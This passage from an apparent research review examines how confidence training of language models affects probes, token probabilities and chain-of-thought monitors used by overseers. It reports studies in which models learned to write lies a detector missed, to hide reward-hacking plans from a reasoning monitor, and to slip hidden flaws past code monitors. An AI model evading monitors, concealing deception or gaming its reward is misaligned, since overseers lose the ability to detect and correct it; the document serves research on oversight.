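Users can partly correct for overconfidence by themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI system's confidence score to predict whether it was right, and got feedback after every attempt. Over the first ten of 50 attempts, people shown overconfident scores were right 55% of the time, compared with 62% for people shown well-centred scores. Over the last ten, the figures were 87% and 86%. Practice could help because the overconfident scores still separated right answers from wrong ones, which Model B's constant 0.6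 does not.

People asking about the bridge won't get feedback for years, if ever. Honest confidence figures would therefore be most useful to them on questions where training gives the least assurance that the figures are honest.

The case for closing the gap is sound when the model's stated confidence has come to express its internal estimate, but a small gap alone doesn't show that. A developer would also need to show, on questions kept out of training, that stated confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones and that the internal measure still does so as well as it did before. Model B would fail the first test, and a model whose internal readings had drifted would fail the second. A model that uses misleading wording could pass both, so a developer would have to compare the responses themselves to find it, as with the paired summaries in *JANUS*.

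## What changes inside a model after confidence training

To tell whether training improved a model's stated confidence or changed its internal confidence, researchers have to measure the internal confidence in the same way before and after training. Few have done this. Most who have looked inside trained models either compared hidden states in general or fitted a new probe after training. Their results mostly suggest that training helps a model state what its hidden states already indicated. But the experiments cover ordinary mistakes, not sycophancy or concealment, and none shows that a monitor built before training would still work afterwards.

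### A change centred on the confidence figure

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B to reason through a question, answer it and then state a confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, as in RLCR. They tested the model on factual questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

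| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

The first ECE is too low to fit the other figures. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training, so either the numbers come from different sets of answers or one of them is wrong. The paper also gives two ECEs for the trained model, 0.119 over 2,500 questions and 0.036 on a set of 500. The improvement is still clear, because the model stated confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and only 3.9% afterwards.

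A model could achieve much of this by stating its average accuracy every time, but this model's stated confidence also became more closely correlated with the share of its sampled answers that were right, rising from 0.180 to 0.524. On questions where it stated at least 0.7, its samples were right 23.6% of the time before training and 78.1% after. The trained model's scale was still coarse, with only seven different figures, and on questions where it stated between 0.5 and 0.7, its samples were right 37.6% of the time.

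Guo and colleagues looked for where training had changed the model by comparing the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to the next token at each point in a response. The largest difference per token was at the confidence digit. The probabilities hardly changed for the label before it, "Confidence:", or for most of the reasoning. But a response contains far more reasoning tokens than digits, so the small differences in the reasoning added up to most of the total.

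They also used a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the digits the model would be most likely to output if the network ended there. The original model ended mainly on high confidence figures for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted the figures for many of the wrong answers to low ones. This fits the better outcome, in which the model learns to state an estimate it already had.

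Another test suggests that this estimate isn't stored in the digit itself. Replacing the hidden state at the digit barely changed the output, while replacing the state at a random point in the reasoning usually changed it more. Guo and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because each intervention changed only one token's state, but it is consistent with the model accumulating evidence about its answer during its reasoning and reading it out at the end.

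### Why similar hidden states are weak evidence about probes

Guo and colleagues measured the overall change in hidden states with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, CKA works out which inputs produce similar hidden states and which produce different ones, then measures how well the two patterns agree. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the two models, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. The common linear form is

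CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the patterns match exactly, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

At the confidence digit, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a structure the model already had and did not need to build a new one.

Training a model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning gave a different result. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. Hidden states at the marker moved further from the original model's through the late layers, and the next-token probabilities changed both at the marker and around it. Yet training had changed the weights of both trained models by similar amounts and in similar parts of the network.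 The size of a weight update is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the hidden states.

The marker was a useful warning. On average in the paper, it appeared in about 82% of wrong answers after training, up from 46%, but also in about 36% of right ones, up from 3%. An overseer who already had a probe on the late layers would need to recheck the probe.

The other model needs the same check, even though its CKA is near 1. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40 while CKA at that position hardly changed. CKA can miss a change that matters this much to the output partly because it subtracts averages, which removes any shift common to all inputs. Such a shift could push every probe reading past a fixed alarm threshold, or keep every reading below it.

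CKA can also miss the loss of a single feature. Suppose a hidden state consists of 100 independent features with equal variance, and one of them indicates concealment. If training deletes that feature, linear CKA falls only to √0.99, or about 0.995, but the accuracy of a probe that relied on the feature drops to chance. If training instead rotated all the hidden states together, CKA would be exactly 1, but a probe fitted beforehand would read the wrong direction. Refitting the probe would correct for the rotation, provided that the overseer had labelled examples of concealment.

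The choice of inputs matters even more. Guo and colleagues compared hidden states on factual questions, at the token where the model states its confidence. A feature that activates only when a model withholds what it knows would barely vary across those inputs, so CKA would provide almost no information about it. The result is good evidence that confidence training didn't reorganise how the model represents confidence, but very weak evidence about a concealment probe.

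Confidence training can also change behavior other than the stated confidence it targets. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* reports that models began to check their own reasoning after fine-tuning on confidence labels, although the training examples did not teach them to do so. This may well be an improvement, but a probe fitted to the old style of reasoning would then be applied to text unlike the text it was fitted on.

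### Replacing the model's figure with its success rate

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, a kind of training that can make a model overconfident as a side effect. The model answers a question, and a second copy of it, which can also see a correct solution or a demonstration, calculates how likely it would be to write each word of that answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the second's. The second copy has good reason to be nearly certain because of the extra information, but the first copy learns the same certainty without having that information.

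Their method, CaOPD, changes the confidence figure that the model learns from. The model answers each question several times, and a program checks the answers. Eight answers per question were enough. If three of the eight are right, CaOPD replaces the stated confidence with 0.375, both in the model's response and in the material shown to the second copy, where the original figure is often 1.0. Distillation then continues as usual. Zhang and colleagues recalculate the success rates during training so that the target keeps up as the model improves.

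The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B when the second copy sees a demonstration.

| | Science, accuracy | Science, ECE | Tool use, accuracy | Tool use, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0% | 0.587 | 64.7% | 0.324 |
| Ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.321 |
| CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.266 | 70.6% | 0.228 |

On the science questions, average stated confidence was 0.97 after ordinary distillation and 0.38 after CaOPD. The model went from overstating its accuracy by 48 percentage points to understating it by 12, so it partly exchanged one error for another. Its confidence did become more informative, though. In tool use, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 8.5% to 55.5%. (The first figure is so low because this measure, unlike AUROC, gives no credit for ties, and the model stated nearly the same confidence every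 time.)

Some of the improvement carried over to a new subject. After training on tool use alone, the CaOPD model had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to report its own uncertainty, and had not just picked up the habits of one dataset. That's plausible, but an ECE of 0.358 is still too large for the model's stated confidence to be much use.

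They also say that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse, which their results only partly support. Stated confidence rose in all eight of their comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank each time.

CaOPD reached 80.3% accuracy on the science questions, with an ECE of 0.141, when it used a version of distillation that relies on the model's own successful answers. RLCR had almost the same ECE, 0.143, but its accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 74.5% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues had found that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

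### Do the internal probabilities stay sharp?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that CaOPD teaches the model to state doubt without making it less certain internally as it reasons. They argue that the confidence figure comes at the end, so the probabilities of earlier words can't depend on it. Accuracy rose during training just as it did under ordinary distillation, and they infer from this that the token probabilities stayed concentrated on a few choices. They do not measure those probabilities directly.

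A language model uses the same weights for every token, so an update that lowers the confidence figure can also change how the model writes the reasoning that comes before it. CaOPD keeps the training target for the reasoning almost unchanged, which should limit this effect but may not eliminate it.

Accuracy is also a poor substitute for the missing measurement. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.95 before training and 0.60 afterwards. If it always chooses the most likely option, its answer and accuracy stay the same, but an overseer reading the answer-token probability would see a large drop.

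If the claim is true, it is only partly good news for oversight. Zhang and colleagues say that distillation makes token probabilities sharper than the model's evidence justifies. If CaOPD preserves that sharpness, a model's stated confidence in an answer might be 0.4 while the answer's token probability is 0.95. The user would get a better figure than before, but the overseer would have a worse check on it, because the token probability would be high whether or not the answer was correct.

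*Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025) measured the entropy of token probabilities during reasoning before and after a reward-guided training method that also improved calibration. Average entropy fell from 0.431 to 0.405, so the model became slightly more certain. The paper interprets this as more stable reasoning, but entropy would also fall if the model lost justified doubt, and the average doesn't show which happened.

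It also matters which tokens a reported "token probability" refers to. When Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with token probabilities, AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question, but they used the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence figure, not of the answer. These probabilities measure stated confidence more finely but give no independent evidence about the model's internal confidence in its answer.

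### A forecaster and its probe

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict news events. According to the prompts in the forecasting dataset, a Brier rule will score the model's stated confidence p, with −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward minus 1. However, the study isn't a clean test of confidence training, because they describe the training only as an approach based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and don't state whether the actual reward followed the rule in the prompts.

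On 3,020 forecasts, a probe fitted to the forecaster's hidden states was better calibrated than its stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 compared with 0.093, although the two ranked forecasts almost equally well. Both were less well calibrated on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's coverage, where the ECE was 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. Stated confidence also had an AUROC of only 0.587 on those questions.

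The equal ranking might mean that training taught the model to state what its hidden states indicated. In two GLM models without this forecasting training, probes ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.768 against 0.669 and 0.783 against 0.691. But these are different models with different prompts, and the probe's advantage in the first model was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed responses that gave away the answer early. Without results from the same probe on the forecaster before its training, the comparison only hints that training had this effect.

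Sarfati and colleagues also audited the forecaster's written reasoning by removing one news article at a time from the prompt and checking whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs of the same prompt. When the researchers instead inserted a misleading article, the forecaster usually adopted the false evidence and cited it. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 12 of 489 questions.

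Across both tests, changes in a probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. For changes in the reasoning, the correlation was 0.215 in the removal test. In the 107 cases where the reasoning gave no sign of a change, the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

The paper calls the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. The probe was tested against the change in the model's stated probability, which an overseer could see without a probe by running both versions of the prompt. The probe adds evidence that the model's internal estimate moved too. It can't show that the model was hiding the article's influence, because a model may just fail to mention what affected it. The audit covers only the finished forecaster, so it can't show whether training made such omissions more or less common.

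The forecaster's confidence also seems to form early. In a 32-billion-parameter version, confidence stated without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with confidence stated after full reasoning. A probe on the smaller version already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. In Guo and colleagues' model, the reasoning seemed to contribute more. An overseer comparing a model before and after training would therefore benefit from probing it at several points, because training could move a signal from one point to another.

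### The nearest comparison before and after training

The best before-and-after evidence on probes comes from a side experiment in the forecasting paper. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with DCPO, a method that calculates separate updates for the reasoning and the stated confidence. They fitted one correctness probe to the original model and another to the trained one, and tested both on 580 answers to competition problems.

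| | Original model | After DCPO |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.752 | 0.865 |
| ECE, probe | 0.083 | 0.143 |

After training, a probe could still separate right answers from wrong ones, if anything better than before, and token probability improved even more at this. This is evidence against the worst outcome, in which training makes the model's stated confidence look good while erasing its internal information about errors. But the probe's calibration got worse, so a threshold chosen for the original model might not suit the trained one.

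The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers fitted a new probe to the trained model, at a different layer, so the result shows that the information was still present but not that the old probe could still detect it. DCPO also rewards correct answers, so the improvement may have come from learning maths rather than from learning to state confidence. The two models had different prompts. Because the problems used to fit the probe overlapped with those used to train the model, the paper cautions that the results "do not establish training-invariant correctness representations".

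Confidence training can also change a model's answers, which complicates comparisons of probes before and after training. After Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its success rate, the model's accuracy on a benchmark not used in training rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, perhaps partly because training had improved the format of its answers. A probe tested before and after such a change is tested on different answers, and one set may be easier to classify.

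### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

Even if training leaves the internal signals intact, a model may learn to report the wrong one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The researchers read these predictions from a probe trained together with the network, not from the models' written output, so the predictions are a kind of internal confidence that training shaped directly.

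They compared each prediction with two properties of the original model's answers. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. Consistency was how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of three others, including the right one, 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

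On arithmetic questions that closely resembled the training ones, one Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it had not seen in training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Across models and datasets, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data, even though the training target was always accuracy.

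Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two things. On familiar topics, they learned their own track record, much as an outside observer could. On other topics, they relied on how settled their answer was, a signal available for any question. This second kind of learning appeared earlier in training. It was still present when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where the link to accuracy largely disappeared.

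This matters most to an overseer when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because checking agreement across samples already misses those errors. On unfamiliar questions, a model that learned to state this kind of confidence would report high confidence in those answers too, even if the training had looked excellent on every question similar to those in the training set. The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, so it may overstate the problem for models that reason before answering. But it gives a reason to expect that good calibration on questions people can check won't fully extend to questions they can't.

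### The measurement nobody seems to have made

A limited search found no study that measured how well any signal detects sycophancy or concealment both before and after confidence training. This is the most important gap in the evidence. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether training a model to state its internal confidence "sharpens or instead degrades the internal signal".

The nearest study on sycophancy, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), describes training a model to be sycophantic and then measuring the calibration of its answer probabilities. Expected calibration error rose by 0.006 from the original model's, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Even a clear effect would not have shown how confidence training changes the detection of sycophancy. In the nearest study on concealment, Asad and colleagues found that reported belief in deceptive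 answers stayed low after fine-tuning on unethical choices, but the fine-tuning had no confidence target.

The studies of correctness can't fill this gap, because a correctness probe should give a low reading to both honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods. It could work just as well even if training had erased whatever distinguished the two.

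## The rule against training on signals used for monitoring

Developers have to choose what to train on without knowing how their choice will affect the signals they use for monitoring. Many AI safety researchers follow the rule of not training on a signal that they use for monitoring.

The rule exists because a model penalized for a warning sign can learn to avoid the sign without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a probe detects a lie. The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by lying in a way the probe misses, and training reinforces whichever it happens to do. If it learns to lie undetected, the developer has a dishonest model and a probe that no longer reveals the dishonesty.

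### Where the rule comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made this argument in 2022. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a prohibition. Byrnes (2026) quotes it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Under this rule, if an AI produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T analyses M, developers may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving.

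Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had published the best-known evidence that month, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks while a second model monitored its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Training penalised the model when the monitor found a plan to cheat, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

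The design may have made it unusually easy for the model to hide its cheating. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect on reasoning. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy points out that the model therefore had to change only what it wrote about its plans. If the monitor had also seen the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the cheating in both the reasoning and the code.

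Mowshowitz's scheme doesn't settle how to treat a confidence gap. The gap is the difference between stated confidence, which is part of the output, X, and a probe's reading, which comes from the analysis technique, T. Whether training on the gap breaks the rule therefore depends on which of the two values the training can change.

### Lie detectors that help label the data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured how often training with a lie detector teaches a model to evade the detector instead of being honest. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question and two replies, one of which contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children. When the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, one reply admits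 the incident and the other denies it.

The lie detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, fitted to 5% of the examples. For the rest, Cundy and Gleave simulated labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. A truthful reply scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. These points set the odds that a labeller would prefer one reply to the other, so an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the paper gives 5%, but its formula implies about 12%. The detector affected training only through the labels.

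They then trained models on these labels by two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the model only on pairs of replies already in the dataset, without having it write new ones. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
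|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive replies jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The GRPO models did more than respond to the average payoff for lying. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns

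2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average. That exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when t is below one third. The GRPO models still lied at detection rates of around two thirds, which suggests that they had learned to write the kinds of lies the detector missed. Their lies did in fact get past the detector with very high probability. DPO models had little chance to learn this without trying replies of their own, and they mostly followed the labellers' overall preference for lies or truth.

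### What made honesty more likely

A KL penalty also had a large effect on honesty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, which here was a copy from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model comes to give a certain reply every time, though the reference model would give it only once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With β at 0.1, that costs 0.69 points, most of the 1-point advantage of an undetected lie over the truth. With β at 0.01, it costs only 0.07. A strong penalty therefore discourages the odd phrasing that a model might need to fool a detector.

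When the detector caught about 70% of lies and the penalty β was below 0.05, around 90% of the replies were undetected lies. As β rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. At β = 0.001, the lowest setting, the model answered every question with nearly the same evasive template, which began with a note of caution and then cited vague "initial reports". The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies, apparently because the reward model's training data contained too few successful lies for it to learn from them.

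A KL penalty keeps a model honest only if the reference model is mostly honest, and Llama had already received honesty training. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such strong penalties are practical for the most advanced reasoning models, whose developers use lower and lower values of β. Larger models have clearer internal signs of lying, which makes detectors more accurate, but they might learn to evade a detector from fewer examples. The experiment used one dataset and simulated labellers, so the detection rate at which honesty collapsed may differ in other settings.

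The evasion was also incomplete. Almost all the replies from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. A model trained against a confidence gap alarm that goes off at 0.4 could similarly learn to keep its gaps at 0.35. An overseer who looked only at the number of alarms would miss this, but a plot of all the gaps might show an unusual cluster just below the threshold.

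### A probe as the source of reward

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internals, deliberately uses these tools to train models. In its essay *intentional design*, it describes the aim as shaping what a model learns from each training example. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the company's most detailed test of the idea, and trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers.

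The method starts with two monitoring probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When the estimate is high, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes grade its response, one for retractions and one for corrections, and their grades provide most of the reward. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check facts. Using the probes in training cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade every response.

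During training, Prasad and colleagues fed the model's responses to a frozen copy of the original model and applied the reward probes to the copy's hidden states. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. The researchers also multiplied the probe's grade by scores for legibility and relevance, so that gibberish the probe happened to grade highly would earn little reward.

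The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims) than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The retractions and corrections themselves removed the other 13. Training alone doesn't account for the whole reduction, because the system also generated 32 candidate responses for each doubtful claim and used the monitoring probes to choose among them. The untrained model, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted into the answer, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

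The training doesn't seem to have ruined the probes. When the researchers moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained model, the share of false claims that the model fixed or retracted hardly changed, though they checked this in only one training run. The monitoring probes, which were never used in the reward, were correct on 85% of the claims they flagged in the trained model's answers, but they caught only 56% of its false claims. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less.

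Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so mistakes the probes learned from Gemini could go unnoticed. The researchers audited samples by hand, but they accept that a model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

Prasad and colleagues attribute much of the lack of evasion to the frozen copy, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cundy and Gleave also applied their detector to the original model's hidden states, and models trained with GRPO still evaded it by changing what they wrote. A frozen copy prevents a model from evading the probe by altering its own hidden states, but the model can still choose words that lower the probe's score on the copy.

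A more important difference is that honesty lowered the model's reward in DolusChat, because the labellers preferred a successful lie to the truth. In Goodfire's experiment, a model that didn't know the right fact could retract its claim and still earn a good reward, which gave it an easy, honest way to satisfy the probe.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the abstract of a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that makes a similar distinction for rewards on reasoning. They divide the total reward into one term that depends on the final output and another that depends on the chain of thought. They predict that the reasoning will become less useful to a monitor if the two terms conflict, stay as useful if they are unrelated, and become more useful if they support each other. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor and were also difficult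 to optimise. DolusChat looks like a case of conflict, while Goodfire's rewards mostly supported each other.

### The debate over exceptions

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues against a blanket ban in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already reward outputs that look good to a judge, which also encourages outputs that only look good. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on internals is any worse. Internals may even be the best place to check some things, such as whether a model behaved well only because someone was watching.

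Nanda expects training to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on its task only by evading a probe, the probe has to be very robust. If it can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to evade than good behavior is to learn. He worries more about refitting the probe every 100 steps or so, because training then penalizes each new way of encoding the information that evaded the previous probe. Enough refitting could produce a model whose hidden states no probe can read. If the probe stays frozen during training, a developer can probably recover the signal by fitting a new one afterward.

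In a reply, Bronson Schoen says that the rule depends on keeping some detector out of training, and that a model's internals are the last place left to check. If a developer trains on a model's outputs, its reasoning can still reveal a problem, and if training makes the reasoning unreliable, its hidden states may still reveal one. Once a developer has trained on the hidden states too, finding no bad signs could just mean that the model has hidden them there as well. Schoen thinks companies should have to show that a method doesn't teach models to hide problems, but expects them to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it does.

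Nanda answers that a model's internals provide many signals. If a linear probe fails, a more complex one might still work, and a probe for a different concept might be unaffected. He also doubts that current lie detectors are good enough to justify giving up so much to protect them. But their unreliability could also be a reason not to train on them, because an unreliable detector is a poor source of reward. In DolusChat, the models trained with the weaker detectors were the ones that learned to lie.

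*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some of the available signals for training and saving others for evaluation. This only helps if the two sets miss different things. A second probe on the same layer, fitted to the same examples, might miss the same lies as the first. There is some evidence that training against several signals makes evasion harder. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding detection. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When it had to evade both monitors, reasoning no longer helped it succeed. But a developer who uses more signals in training has fewer left for checking the result.

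Byrnes accepts the rule for language models but makes an exception for systems in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways, as they do in his account of the human brain. In the brain, something like an internal probe reads a belief, such as that a friend is suffering, and changes what the person wants. The resulting reward doesn't directly rewrite the belief, so it doesn't teach the brain to hide the belief from the probe. A language model has no such separation, because the weights that produce its answers also produce the hidden states that a probe reads. Byrnes adds in a later note that even with the separation, a system that happened on an undetected form of deception would earn more reward and repeat it.

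### What developers have disclosed

The industry has adopted a mild version of the rule for chains of thought. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, treats monitoring a model's reasoning as one of several layers of protection. Monitoring works best against harms that a model can't cause without reasoning at length in writing. The brief recommends that developers, all else being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that they test how easy their models' reasoning is to monitor, and publish the results.

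Companies can break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects disclosures from Anthropic's system cards and risk reports. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, near the end of its training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so.

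Redwood Research credits OpenAI with keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models didn't rely much on readable reasoning. It estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the inputs were faulty, such a check would miss all of them only about once in 4,000 attempts. The same check would have less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, so Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which a program alters the reasoning, leaves the rest of the response alone and checks whether the reward changes.

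These disclosures concern written reasoning, not probes or confidence gaps, but they are relevant to any promise to keep a confidence signal out of training. A developer could intend to keep a probe out of training and still let its readings affect the reward through one faulty training environment among hundreds. The automatic test would work for probes too, because if training ignores a probe's readings, changing them should never change a reward.

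### Rewarding stated confidence for correctness

RLCR and similar methods, which reward accurate stated confidence, fit Mowshowitz's version of the rule because the reward uses no internal measure. They also encourage the model to use the signs of doubt in its hidden states. As long as the answer key is right, the reward favors the accurate stated confidence that the overseer wants.

The best argument that confidence training breaks the rule is that overseers can monitor stated confidence too. In Asad and colleagues' experiments, the most useful warning of deception was usually the model's own stated rating of how likely its answer was to be true. An overseer who relies on that rating and also trains it is training on a monitoring signal. If the answer key is reliable, training should improve the warning by lowering the ratings of false answers. But if a grader marks a lie as correct, the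 Brier score penalizes the model for honestly giving it a low rating, so training would raise the ratings of the lies that people fail to catch.

Training on outputs can also affect signals that never enter the reward. According to the abstract of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to make its reasoning look safe. Because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. In confidence training, if a marker wrongly accepts an answer that the model gave with high confidence, the update also reinforces the reasoning behind it, including any step where the model ignored a doubt. Commercial models may already show a similar effect. A writer at Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning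 than OpenAI's do, mainly because training on outputs has affected the reasoning, rather than because of the accidental exposures.

On balance, rewarding correctness doesn't break the rule if the overseer monitors probes or token probabilities, but does if the overseer uses stated confidence as a warning sign. In that case, the harm depends on how often the grader is wrong. The training could also change probe readings and token probabilities as a side effect. Rewarding a model for sounding suitably confident to human raters is harder to defend, because a rater's approval can conflict with the truth on any question the rater can't check.

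### Rewarding agreement with an internal score

Some methods train the model to match its stated confidence, c, to an internal score, s. Suppose the penalty is (c − s)², and the model states 0.9 when a probe reads 0.1. The derivative of the penalty is 1.6 with respect to c and −1.6 with respect to s. If training can change both, it pushes the stated confidence down and the probe's reading up equally hard. How far each one moves depends on how easily the network can change it. Both changes close the gap, but the user sees a warning only if the stated confidence falls.

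Agreement across samples has the same weakness. A model that states 0.95 confidence but gives the same name in only 11 of 20 samples can close the gap by stating 0.55 or by learning to give that name every time. A reward for a small gap favors both equally, but the second makes the answer no more likely to be right and stops the overseer from using agreement to detect confabulation.

A developer can remove much of this pressure by calculating the scores from the original model before training and using them as fixed targets. Changing the hidden states then doesn't directly reduce the penalty, and the easiest way for the model to reduce it is to state a different confidence figure. Guo and colleagues found that confidence training changed Llama-3-8B's probabilities most at the confidence figure, although they rewarded correctness rather than agreement with a probe. Users would also usually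 get a better confidence figure.

Even with fixed targets, the gap no longer works as a warning sign, because a small gap after training shows only that training worked. Reinforcement learning also brings back the risk that the model learns to raise the probe's score by changing its wording, because it writes new answers during training and each one needs a new score. Suppose the model rewrites its doubtful claim about the bridge in the assured style of an engineering manual, and the probe on a frozen copy now reads 0.85 instead of 0.1. If the model states 0.9, the gap has shrunk to 0.05, though the model knows no more about the bridge than before. The GRPO models in DolusChat defeated their detector in this way.

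Training directly on the gap breaks the rule more clearly than other ways of training confidence, because it optimises the same quantity the overseer monitors. It may still be worth doing with a frozen probe if the overseer stops treating the gap measured by that probe as a warning sign and has other signals with different weaknesses. It is much harder to justify if the developer keeps refitting the probe during training, or if the gap was the overseer's only evidence of concealment.

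### Choosing the version with the smallest gap

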